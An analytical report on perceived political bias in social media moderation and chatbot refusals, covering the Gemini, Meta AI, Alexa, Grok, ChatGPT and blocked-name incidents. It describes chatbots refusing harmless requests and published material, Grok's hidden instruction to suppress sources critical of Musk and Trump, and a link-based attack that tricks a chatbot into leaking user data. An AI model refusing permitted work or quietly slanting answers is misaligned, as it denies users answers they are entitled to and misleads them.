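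Inequality can also come from a badly designed system whose owner knows about the problem. Haimson and colleagues recount that in 2019, Facebook researchers tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that they would disable Black users' accounts 50 percent more often than white users'. Managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. Black users had grounds to suspect that Instagram treated them unfairly, whether the managers' reason was prejudice, cost or fear of what the research might reveal.

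### How a neutral rule can produce unequal penalties

In January 2021, Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump, and many conservatives saw political bias. A report from New York University's Stern School of Business responded that no trustworthy large study had found ideological removal of conservative content, and called the accusation itself disinformation. The lack of such a study was weak evidence for that conclusion, because companies rarely gave outsiders the records needed to do one. Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship* cites evidence that right-leaning Facebook pages got as much engagement as left-leaning ones, or more. But a site can still remove some conservative pages unfairly while making others popular.

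Mohsen Mosleh, Qi Yang and colleagues made a more direct comparison in a *Nature* paper, which Mosleh (2024) summarises in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. They randomly selected 9,000 Twitter users from 100,000 who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used a hashtag supporting Trump and half had used one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

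Either even-handed or biased enforcement could produce a gap of that size. Suppose, with invented figures, that 9 percent of the Biden group and 39.2 percent of the Trump group broke Twitter's rules, and that Twitter suspended half of the rule-breakers in each. The suspension rates would be 4.5 and 19.6 percent. Now suppose that only 28 percent of the Trump group broke the rules, and that Twitter suspended 70 percent of them but still only half of the Biden group's rule-breakers. The suspension rates would be the same, but Twitter would be punishing the Trump group more harshly for the same conduct.

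To choose between these possibilities, Mosleh and colleagues compared the news sites that each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness. Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of political bias, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. The researchers found a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

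The difference in behaviour was therefore large enough to account for much or all of the gap in suspensions. This doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the gap, because sharing links to unreliable sites is only an indirect measure of rule-breaking. Mosleh acknowledges that the analysis can't exclude bias by the platform. David Rand, one of the paper's authors, adds that the politically active users in the study were not typical of Americans, and that the same reasoning would apply if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often.

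A critic could still object that people chose to make misinformation an offence, and that different rules would have penalised different users. The study compares behaviour under a rule against misinformation, but it doesn't settle whether a platform should have such a rule or how strictly to define it.

A 2025 study by Thomas Renault, Mosleh and Rand relied on the judgments of volunteers instead of professional fact-checkers. X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The researchers examined notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Notes flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*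 (2025), and the researchers found that this was not simply because X had more Republican users. In Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, Renault and his colleagues predict that Republicans will receive more penalties even on platforms that replace fact-checkers with such notes.

This is stronger evidence than the Twitter study on one point. Users from both camps had to agree on each verdict, so a biased company or a liberal profession can't easily explain the result. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that requiring agreement lets the most divisive posts escape moderation. The 2.3 figure covers only posts that both camps could agree were misleading, and the posts that divided them might show a larger gap,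 a smaller one or none. Mosleh and Rand worked on both studies, so a separate team has yet to confirm the pattern.

These findings don't show whether a particular user's suspicion of censorship was correct. A moderator could have suspended one Trump supporter out of spite even if Twitter enforced its rules evenly overall, and many suspended users could have broken the rules even if enforcement was biased overall.

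### Why people accept some decisions and reject others

A platform can apply its rules correctly and still fail to convince the person whose post it removed. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a body has the right to make a decision, even one they dislike. The psychologist Tom Tyler studied it in police forces and courts. His account of procedural justice holds that people are more likely to accept an authority if it follows a fair procedure, makes decisions carefully, treats them with respect and seems to have good motives. The perception of good motives matters most here, since a user who trusts a company's intentions has less reason to think a refusal is politically motivated. Tyler also recognised a limit to this account, which is that many people simply consider a decision legitimate when it gives them what they wanted.

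Explaining a removal can make the procedure look fairer. Suzor and colleagues recommend that platforms tell users which content they acted on, which rule it broke, and what part people and automated systems played in finding it and making the decision. With that information, the owner of the Australian page could have compared the post with the rule before blaming politics.

Such an explanation might make a removal seem fairer, but Suzor and colleagues did not test whether it does, and some of the users they studied distrusted the explanations they had received. Naming the rule also doesn't explain why the company adopted it. Suzor and colleagues therefore want platforms to help users understand who makes the rules and how, though they warn that a company can publish information for show, to avoid being held to account.

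Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested whether users' views of a moderation decision's legitimacy depend on who makes it. They showed American Facebook users a series of contentious posts, each with a randomly chosen decision attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Each participant saw all four kinds of decision-maker and answered questions designed to measure how legitimate they found the decisions.

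The researchers expected experts and juries to have high legitimacy, since both are more independent of the company than its contractors and software. Experts had more legitimacy than algorithms, but also more than juries. Participants' comments suggested that they preferred group decisions and could accept an algorithm if people supervised it.

Whether participants agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than any of this. The researchers assigned decisions at random, so the same person could agree with the decision on one post and disagree with the next, and they saw the decisions they agreed with as more legitimate. A company that hands its hardest cases to a respected panel can therefore expect to gain some legitimacy, but not enough to satisfy people who wanted a different result.

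The experiment may understate the effect of a good procedure. Participants read short descriptions of the decision-makers and judged posts by strangers. They didn't go through an appeal, receive a careful answer or watch a panel reach fair decisions over several years. Pan and colleagues discuss the political scientist James Gibson's work on "diffuse support", a store of goodwill that leads people to put up with decisions they oppose. Their example is the Supreme Court, whose standing barely suffered after its ruling in *Bush v. Gore* decided the 2000 presidential election. The court had built up that goodwill over generations, which no AI company has had time to do.

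### What carries over to chatbots

Social media users who are told little about a removal guess at the motives behind it, and there is no obvious reason chatbot users would behave differently. They may also apply theories they formed on social media to chatbots. Someone who already believes, as most Americans do, that sites intentionally censor political views could strongly expect a chatbot to do the same before ever using it. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

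The finding that agreement with an outcome matters more than the procedure probably applies to AI restrictions too. That is a problem for systems that refuse too much, because a person whose harmless question a filter has blocked disagrees with the outcome almost by definition. Telling that person that a panel of biologists approved the filter might help a little, going by Pan and colleagues, but less than answering the question would.

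When a platform removes a post, other people can't read it, and the abortion activists feared that their side would lose a public argument as a result. A chatbot's refusal doesn't take away an audience in this way, because nobody else would have seen the prompt. The user loses an answer, which may matter a great deal to a patient but very little to someone who was only curious. The difference is smaller when people use a chatbot to write for the public. If it declines to draft a campaign leaflet for one side, the user may feel that the company has interfered in politics, although the user can still write the leaflet without help.

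Chatbot users also have fewer people to suspect. On social media, an opponent can report a post, and some people who complained to OnlineCensorship.org blamed organised groups for triggering automatic removals. One Turkish user blamed paid government agents. Strangers can't see or report a private prompt, so chatbot users may blame the company more.

Testing a theory is also much easier and less risky for chatbot users. The Turkish user had received three 30-day bans in a row, and posting again to find out the rule would have risked a fourth. A chatbot user can usually reword a question within seconds. If the second version works, the user has learned that the subject itself was not off limits, which counts against some political explanations. But rewording often changes several things at once. Someone who replaces "attack" with "criticise" and also drops a politician's name can't tell which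 change mattered, or whether either did, since the chatbot might have answered the original question on a second try.

Trying another chatbot has a similar weakness. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022) compared the guidelines of 14 social media platforms and found that all of them banned certain kinds of abuse but had no consensus on what else to moderate. If AI companies differ in the same way, a second chatbot's answer shows that its maker set different rules, but not that the first company had a political reason for its choice.

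Chatbot refusals, like Twitter suspensions, can fall more heavily on one party's supporters without political bias. If those supporters more often ask questions that resemble dangerous ones, a filter with no political content will refuse them more often. Mosleh and colleagues could only observe how Twitter users behaved, but an outside researcher can test a chatbot with pairs of prompts that differ only in the party. But anyone could check whether Twitter had suspended a public account, while chatbot refusals happen in private conversations. Only the company can count how many refusals its real users receive and see whether one side gets more of them.

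## What lay behind the refusals most often called political?

Outsiders occasionally learn what caused a restriction, usually because an outcry forced the company to explain it. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI each gave such an explanation between February 2024 and February 2025, after their AI products handled a political or racial subject in a way that looked one-sided. All four have since changed the products involved, but outsiders can still check at least part of each explanation. A fifth dispute, from March 2026, concerns ChatGPT's warnings about Republican fundraising links.

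### Google's image generator, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that it would not draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Brookings also mentions inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers and of US senators from the 1800s. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the images often played down white people or left them out.

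Some users said Google's AI image generator had an anti-white bias, according to *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*, an Associated Press report carried by Value the Markets. Conservatives blamed a "woke" agenda in the technology industry.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to generate images of any group.

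The Nazi pictures support the first part of this explanation. A rule that adds variety to every picture of people, whatever the historical setting, would produce Black Nazis. A company that wanted to flatter minorities at white people's expense would have had no reason to put Black men in Nazi uniform. The pictures of Vikings and Founding Fathers are weaker evidence, since either an indiscriminate rule or a political purpose could have produced them.

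Raghavan's explanation of the refusals is less detailed. He didn't say what had made the model more cautious, or why it would treat a request for a white person as sensitive. If the model had learned to treat any mention of race as risky, it should have refused requests for Black people about as often as requests for white people. He said that "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" should both have worked, but gave no figures for how often either kind of request failed.

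The day before Raghavan's post, Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people. It promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it. The pause prevented more bad pictures but also kept outsiders from running such a comparison on the faulty version.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was blunter in a note to staff that NPR reviewed. He wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and called this completely unacceptable (Michigan Public, 2024). He promised updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. His admission doesn't contradict Raghavan's denial, which was only about what Google had intended.

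### Meta AI and the shooting of Trump, July 2024

On 13 July 2024, a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Some people who asked Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, about the shooting got a stock reply that it could not provide information. In other conversations, the chatbot said the shooting had not happened. Facebook also put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph of Trump raising his fist after the attack, marking it as altered.

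Critics accused the technology companies of trying to interfere with the November election, according to TheBlaze's *Facebook admits it incorrectly 'fact-checked' iconic Trump photo*. Fox News' *Trump says Mark Zuckerberg called to apologize about photo of assassination attempt* reports that Trump also complained about Google, saying its autocomplete had failed to suggest searches about the shooting. To someone who had heard both complaints, Meta's refusals could look like part of a coordinated effort.

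Meta said that neither of its own problems came from bias. Kaplan (2024), in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, explained that chatbots are unreliable about events after their training, and that early reports of the shooting were full of confusion and conspiracy theories. Meta had therefore programmed the chatbot not to answer questions about the shooting. Kaplan, then the company's vice president for global policy, conceded that Meta should have updated the replies sooner. He called the false denials hallucinations, the usual term for statements that a model makes up.

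The photograph was mislabelled for a different reason. Someone had doctored it to make the Secret Service agents around Trump appear to smile, and fact-checkers had correctly marked that version as altered. Meta's software then looked for matching images and applied the label to the original as well. PetaPixel's *Facebook Mistook a Real Trump Assassination Photo As Fake* (2024) describes the doctored picture and a USA Today fact-check of it from 15 July, which supports this part of the account. The two images differed only in small details, so a matching error is plausible.

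The evidence for Meta's explanation of the chatbot is less direct. The false denials show that the model did make the kind of error Kaplan said the block was meant to prevent, but they don't show that this was Meta's only reason for the block. A chatbot that spread conspiracy theories about an attempt to kill a presidential candidate would have badly damaged Meta's reputation, so the company's wish to protect itself could explain the block just as well as a wish to prevent harm.

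Testing for partisanship would require knowing whether Meta AI also declined to discuss other breaking news, especially news awkward for Democrats. Kaplan didn't provide that comparison. The timing of the block is also unclear. Futurism wrote that Meta silenced the chatbot after a wave of criticism, but the passage it quoted from Kaplan doesn't mention criticism as a reason. If critics did prompt the block, self-protection becomes a more likely motive.

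Meta updated the chatbot's replies about the shooting, removed the label from the genuine photograph and said it was working on the remaining false answers. Trump said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had apologised to him. The technical reason for avoiding recent events has since weakened. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* says ChatGPT can search the web and link to sources when people ask about elections and breaking news. A chatbot with that ability could still repeat early press errors, but it would not have to rely on training that ended before the event.

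In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". In *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact*, Sanders (2025) objected that he had offered no examples or data. Sanders had an interest in the matter, as the editor of one of the organisations that lost its role. But the photograph would have been a poor example of bias, because the fact-checkers had judged the doctored picture correctly and Meta's own software had mislabelled the real one.

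### Alexa's answers about Trump and Harris, September 2024

In early September 2024, videos with millions of views showed people asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why they should vote for each presidential candidate. Alexa replied that it "cannot provide content that promotes a specific political party or a specific candidate" when asked about Trump, but it gave reasons to vote for Kamala Harris, as KENS 5's *Yes, Amazon Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris but not Trump* confirmed. In one reply to Fox News Digital, it called Harris "a female of color with a comprehensive plan to address racial injustice".

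The users had in effect run a paired-prompt test, and the result looked damning. In a letter to Amazon published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Republican senator Lindsey Graham wrote that conservatives widely believed such companies favoured liberal causes, and that many of them saw the Alexa exchange as "exhibit A of the problem".

Amazon called it an error and later explained it to staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* describes the briefing, citing an unnamed source familiar with it. Amazon employees had written manual overrides (fixed replies that replace Alexa's usual answers) for Trump and Joe Biden, so a user who asked for reasons to vote for Biden would have heard the same refusal. When Biden withdrew on 21 July and Harris entered the race, nobody added an override for her.

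Amazon's reason was that few people were asking about Harris. Between 21 July and 2 September, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times (roughly 325 a day) and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times (roughly five a day).

This account explains why the refusal sounded scripted and the praise did not, and how Amazon could fix the problem within two hours of the video appearing, since an employee only had to add one more override. If Alexa did refuse to promote Biden, as Amazon said, a general plan to help Democrats becomes much less likely. However, the request counts and the story of the missing override come only from Amazon's briefing. The company had reason to be careful with the facts, because a hostile committee could have asked for the records, but outsiders could not check its claims.

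Before the fix, Fox News Digital also got erratic answers from an Echo Show, an Alexa speaker with a screen, as described in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers*. The device answered the question about Trump with the date of the 2020 election and the one about Harris by saying it didn't know who would win in Alaska. It endorsed neither candidate, and it didn't give the scripted refusal when asked about Trump. Amazon's reported explanation does not cover this.

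Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) found further errors that October. Alexa had presented claims as true and credited them to the fact-checkers who had debunked them, on subjects including British politicians' expenses and the origins of the Northern Lights. An assistant this unreliable could easily have produced a political mismatch by accident, but these errors involved a different part of the system, so they don't confirm that an override was missing.

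At the briefing, Amazon apologised and admitted that it had failed to meet its own policy against favouring a party or candidate. It then audited the system and added overrides for all candidates and some other election questions, which made Alexa more even-handed by having it refuse more often.

### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, February 2025

In February 2025, users of X found that the system prompt for Grok 3, then the newest chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reproduced screenshots from a user who posts as Wyatt Walls. Someone who hadn't seen the instruction could have asked Grok who spread misinformation and received an ordinary-looking answer with some of the evidence missing.

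Users concluded that xAI was protecting President Trump and its owner, Elon Musk. Critics pointed out that Musk had promised a chatbot free of such censorship. Musk held considerable power in Trump's administration at the time, so the instruction served both business and political interests.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without asking for approval, thinking it would help. Fortune (2025) reports that he also described the employee as a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said it was plainly inconsistent with the company's values.

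The screenshots and the confirmation show what the instruction said, but not who wanted it. The claim that one employee acted alone rests on Babuschkin's word, and even if it is true, xAI had allowed a single person to change what Grok told the public about its owner.

Babuschkin could fairly say that users were able to read the prompt, since they caught the change by reading it. But the prompt also included an instruction never to display it, according to The Decoder (2025). Babuschkin said this was only to keep the text from appearing in replies by accident. Even if that was the reason, the company could still have left most users unaware of the rule, because few people try to extract a chatbot's instructions.

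Later events made it harder to judge the claim that a lone employee was responsible. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. It then promised to publish Grok's system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that users could inspect it. Two such incidents in four months could mean that xAI had poor control over its prompts, or that it gave this explanation because it was convenient.

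Musk also changed Grok's politics openly. In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and wrote, "Will fix in the morning". By the next day, Brookings recounts, a new version named low birth rates instead. A New York Times comparison of the May and July versions found that answers had moved to the right on more than half of its political questions. This shows that Musk was willing to have Grok's answers changed when he disliked their politics, though not that he ordered the February instruction.

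Brookings found no shift comparable to Grok's in the other mainstream chatbots it tested, so Grok is poor evidence of what rival companies do. Grok itself moved right on the Political Compass Test, but its answers to a Pew quiz still placed it among "establishment liberals".

### ChatGPT's warnings about Republican links, March 2026

The dispute over fundraising links is more recent and less well documented. According to OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, a platform that collects donations for Republicans, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for similar links to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. This raised concerns about political bias, and OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. The entry comes from a database of AI incidents and an AI system wrote its text, so it shows that the complaint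 was recorded but is weak evidence of the details.

Seven weeks before the complaint, OpenAI had described a safety feature that could produce such warnings. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick a chatbot into opening a web address with a user's private information hidden in it. Whoever runs the site can then read that information in its records. To prevent this, OpenAI compares each address with an index of public pages, which it builds without using anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can open an address automatically if the index contains an exact match. If it doesn't, ChatGPT may look for another site or warn the user that the link is unverified.

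As described, the system doesn't judge whether WinRed is reputable. OpenAI wrote that it had decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because strict lists cause too many false alarms. A donation page could therefore trigger a warning because it was new, few public pages linked to it, or its address contained a tracking code unique to one email.

ActBlue's pages can have the same features, however, so the mechanism explains why ChatGPT would warn about a donation link but not why it would warn about only one party's links. Perhaps the index covered ActBlue better. If so, an obscure ActBlue address should also have produced the warning, and a widely shared WinRed address should not have. A test of many addresses from both platforms, matched for age and popularity, could have shown whether the cause was a gap in the index or a rule about Republicans.

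WinRed's supporters already had a similar grievance against Google. In 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission asked the company why Gmail was blocking messages from Republican senders while allegedly letting Democratic ones through. In Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025), experts who track spam said WinRed's bulk emailing had become much more like spam than ActBlue's. Mosleh and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for Twitter suspensions, that a rule can ignore party and still affect one party more. This doesn't show what happened at OpenAI, where the issue was whether a web address was in an index, not how many emails someone had sent.

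### Error, clumsy execution or hidden instruction

In each of these cases, people made a deliberate choice at some point. The cases differ in whether that choice was political and whether people chose the one-sided result.

| Case | What staff did on purpose | What went wrong, by the company's account | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Tuned images to show a range of people | The range appeared where it made no sense, and the model became too cautious | Clumsy execution of an openly held aim |
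| Meta AI | Blocked questions about the shooting | The block stayed too long, and some false answers got through | Clumsy execution of an openly held aim; the photo label was an error |
| Alexa | Blocked promotion of Trump and Biden | Nobody added Harris | Error |
| Grok | Told the model to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | One employee skipped approval | Undisclosed political instruction |
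| ChatGPT links | Added warnings for unverified addresses | A glitch affected WinRed links | Probably error, on thin evidence |

Gemini is the case where both critics and defenders can claim to be right. Google wanted its pictures to include a range of people, and Raghavan defended that aim in the post apologising for the results. Users who suspected that Google's views about representation had shaped the images were correct, but those who thought Google wanted to erase white people went well beyond the evidence.

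Meta also acknowledged its aim, but only after people complained. If the stock reply had said that Meta AI was not answering questions about the shooting because early reports were unreliable, users could at least have considered the company's reason. The delay made a decision about accuracy look like something Meta wanted to hide.

Alexa's policy was even-handed except that it left out Harris. But she had been in the race for six weeks, and a company that cared about neutrality could have added her on the first day without waiting for more people to ask. It is fair to criticize Amazon for being careless about a foreseeable problem, even if nobody there meant to help her.

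Grok's case is different because the instruction itself was one-sided, so nobody has to infer a lean from a pattern of answers. The employee's motive is less clear. A person could write such a line out of political conviction, loyalty to Musk or a wish to spare the company embarrassment. Whatever the motive, users who thought that someone at xAI was shielding the two men were right.

### Why "it was a bug" persuades few people

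A company has reason to call an incident a bug whether or not it was one, so its statement is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would blame a bug 95 percent of the time after a real error and 80 percent of the time after a political decision it wanted to hide. A user who had thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of an error from 50 percent to only about 54 percent. A specific claim that outsiders can check is stronger evidence. The doctored photograph made Meta's explanation more credible because reporters had already seen it and a hidden political rule would not have required such a photograph to exist.

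People also hear about a biased sample of errors. Suppose AI products make 20 embarrassing political mistakes in a year, ten against each party. A Republican hears from friends and favourite news sites about nine of the mistakes that hurt Republicans and one that hurt Democrats. Treating those ten as a fair sample, they would calculate about a 1 percent chance that neutral errors would hit Republicans at least nine times out of ten. Bias would seem obvious, although the mistakes were evenly divided. A Democrat with the opposite news sources could become equally sure that the products were biased against Democrats.

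Real errors may affect one side more than the other, though, even if nobody intends a bias. By Amazon's figures, 98 percent of the requests for reasons to vote for Trump or Harris concerned Trump. A company that writes rules for its most common questions will restrict answers about the most talked-about politician first, and will then seem to favour the politicians it hasn't yet written rules for. The shooting of a presidential candidate likewise led to special rules because the news was so unusual. Part of the pattern that Trump's supporters noticed may have come from how much attention he received.

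Testers can add to the imbalance. If they share an outlook, they may think of failures that would offend them and miss those that would offend others. The Gemini incident is consistent with this, since a few requests for historical scenes would have exposed the problem before launch, but Google has not published enough about its testing to show that it happened. If it did, the one-sided result would have been unintended but would still have reflected the staff's politics or habits, which calling it a bug does not rule out.

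Calling a refusal an error can also hide a decision. Meta AI stayed silent about the shooting because Meta had told it to. Alexa refused to promote Trump because of a rule that Amazon's staff had written, and the mistake was its answer about Harris. Users who thought a person had chosen to restrict those answers were right about that much. When a company describes the whole incident as an error, they may think it is denying something they know to be true.

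A quick repair can deepen suspicion. Amazon's two-hour fix showed that the company took the complaint seriously, but also that employees could turn off a political answer by hand. Someone who had assumed that Alexa's replies came from an impersonal system now had reason to wonder what else employees had adjusted.

The Grok incident is a confirmed example that suspicious users can cite against later denials. xAI, too, said the incident was a mistake that the company had not approved, but the text it removed was an explicit instruction to protect two powerful people. When another company blames a glitch or a single employee, users therefore have some reason to withhold judgement until there is evidence.

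Democratic politicians can be too quick to dismiss conservatives' suspicion of bias. A letter to AI companies from Senator Markey's office, written after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, cites the finding by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that Community Notes flagged more Republican posts than Democratic ones. The letter says the right "has fooled itself" into believing that big tech companies are biased against it. But the study examined posts on X, not chatbots. Conservatives who complained in February 2024 that Gemini treated white people differently were right, and Google's chief executive called that bias.

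## When do restrictions protect the company?

When a chatbot refuses to answer questions about two rival politicians, partisanship is a less likely explanation, but the user still can't tell whether the company wanted to prevent harm or avoid trouble. Some critics think companies mostly want to avoid trouble, whatever reason they give. These critics can point to restrictions that appeared soon after lawsuits, and to others that are much broader than any danger seems to require.

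### The argument that refusals are risk management

In *LLM Cultural Censorship Is Corporate Risk Management*, Hargadon (2026) argues that people who debate whether chatbots are too strict misunderstand what the rules are for. In Hargadon's view, companies mainly want to protect their legal position, standing with regulators and brands, so a system's strictness depends on who would be blamed for a bad answer. A company is responsible for everything its own public chatbot produces, so it makes that product the strictest. Outside developers who use the same model through the API accept responsibility by contract for what their apps produce, so the company can allow them more.

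Anthropic's own figures fit this prediction, since Fable 5.1 helped with harmful requests less often on claude.ai than through the API. But a company that cared only about preventing harm might make the same distinction, because someone in distress may use a consumer site alone at night, while a hospital that builds its own app can add its own checks.

Hargadon also expects models that anyone can download to be strict, because newspapers would name the original developer if one caused harm. But newspapers would also name the developer if the same model caused harm inside another company's app. If bad publicity makes downloadable models strict, it should make the programming interface strict too. Hargadon doesn't explain why a contract matters more than publicity for the interface but not for downloadable models. The main example is DeepSeek's R1. Hargadon writes that its downloadable version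 refused to discuss Tiananmen Square while the official programming interface answered. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so government pressure could explain its refusals at least as well as fear of blame.

El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, reaches a similar conclusion from one refusal. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot declined to summarise an article and a report on Israel's use of AI in the Gaza war, citing "blocked content", and refused again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material. El Touny argues that companies treat controversial questions like any other business risk, because a bad answer could bring a lawsuit or frighten investors, while a stock refusal is easy to give.

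A company can lose a great deal from one scandalous answer, but an unnecessary refusal mostly hurts the user, and few people would sue over one. This imbalance is the best argument for the risk-management view. It could lead even well-meaning employees to choose stricter rules than users need. The company does lose some customers over refusals, as the LMArena votes suggest, but that loss is gradual and rarely makes the news.

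El Touny's comparison is weaker evidence about why Copilot in particular refused. All four companies are American and face the same laws, so legal risk alone can't explain why only Microsoft's chatbot declined. Microsoft may have worried more about its reputation or had a stricter filter for descriptions of violence, and El Touny also considers the filter explanation. El Touny accepts that chatbots need to refuse people with malicious aims and objects mainly to vague refusals about published material.

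Some rules are hard to explain as self-protection. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude not to give doses for illegal drugs, but to describe overdose signs and dangerous drug interactions, and to refer people to three websites on safer drug use, including PsychonautWiki. A company that wanted only to avoid trouble could have told Claude to refuse the whole subject. Recommending PsychonautWiki risks bad publicity, which Anthropic presumably accepted because the information could save lives.

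### How the law rewards caution

Defamation law gives companies a reason to restrict what chatbots write about people. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. El Touny notes that courts have debated whether chatbots qualify, because a chatbot generates its own text instead of passing on somebody else's. If the protection doesn't apply, a company whose chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person might have to defend itself in court.

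Copyright claims can cost far more. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell have sued Anthropic for allegedly using thousands of pirated or scraped songs to train Claude (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). They want up to $150,000 for each song the court finds Anthropic wilfully infringed. For 10,000 songs, that would be $1.5 billion, as much as Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle another copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The publishers are suing over Claude's outputs as well as its training, so any lyrics Claude recites could help their case.

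A company may also face claims that its chatbot contributed to an injury or death. These claims can badly damage its reputation even when the sums are smaller, because the plaintiffs are often grieving families and the evidence includes the conversations.

A company that adopts a safety rule under threat of a lawsuit may still be sincere about safety. Legislators and courts make companies pay for harm partly so that companies will take care to prevent it. If a chatbot stops falsely accusing people of crimes, both the people it would have accused and the company are better off. In such a case, the question of whether the company was protecting the public or itself may have no useful answer.

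Protecting the company and preventing harm call for different restrictions when the cost to the company is out of proportion to the harm. Showing a fan the chorus of a song costs the publisher very little, but the chatbot's company can face a huge legal penalty for it. Slightly bad diet advice given to thousands of people may do real harm without giving any of them a lawsuit worth bringing. A company trying to protect itself would therefore restrict lyrics strictly and take little care over diet advice.

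A company may also choose a cheap restriction that removes its legal risk but inconveniences users. To judge the company's motives, an outsider would need to know whether it would keep the rule if nobody could sue, or if the AI's answer couldn't hurt anyone. Nobody can test either case directly, but some disputes come close to these conditions.

### The names ChatGPT would not produce

Around the start of December 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the chatbot replied that it was unable to produce a response, and then the chat ended. Spelling the name backwards in the request didn't help.

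Users on Reddit's r/conspiracy forum started five threads about the error. Many guessed that ChatGPT was protecting David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that has long been a target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. The error message gave no reason, while this theory at least offered one by pointing to a rich and powerful person who shared the name.

Another David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had a better-documented problem with his name. He had spent years dealing with cancelled travel and frozen payments because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used it as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a syndicated New York Times report. The company said only that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, and it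 fixed the problem within days.

When a reporter asked ChatGPT why it had refused to say the name, it replied that it wasn't sure what had happened and that it could normally mention any name. This reply was not evidence for or against a cover-up, because a language model has no reliable access to the history of a filter that the company runs outside it.

Users and reporters found at least five other blocked names. These were better clues because three belonged to people with a known complaint or request.

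| Blocked name | Who it is | Known connection |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Took legal action after ChatGPT falsely said he had been arrested for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Complained publicly that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Described how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data |
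| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None; he said he had not asked for a block |
| David Faber | American television presenter | None known |

Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, says that Hood settled with OpenAI out of court. Turley told 404 Media that he had never sued the company and that it had never contacted him. A legal threat therefore explains Hood's block well and is a plausible explanation for Turley's, but no current evidence supports it for Zittrain's or Faber's.

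404 Media also tested another legal explanation, that OpenAI might have blocked people connected with the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against it. The newspaper had cited work by both Turley and Zittrain in the case. But ChatGPT responded normally when the reporter entered the names of other writers whose work the newspaper had cited, which is strong evidence against this explanation.

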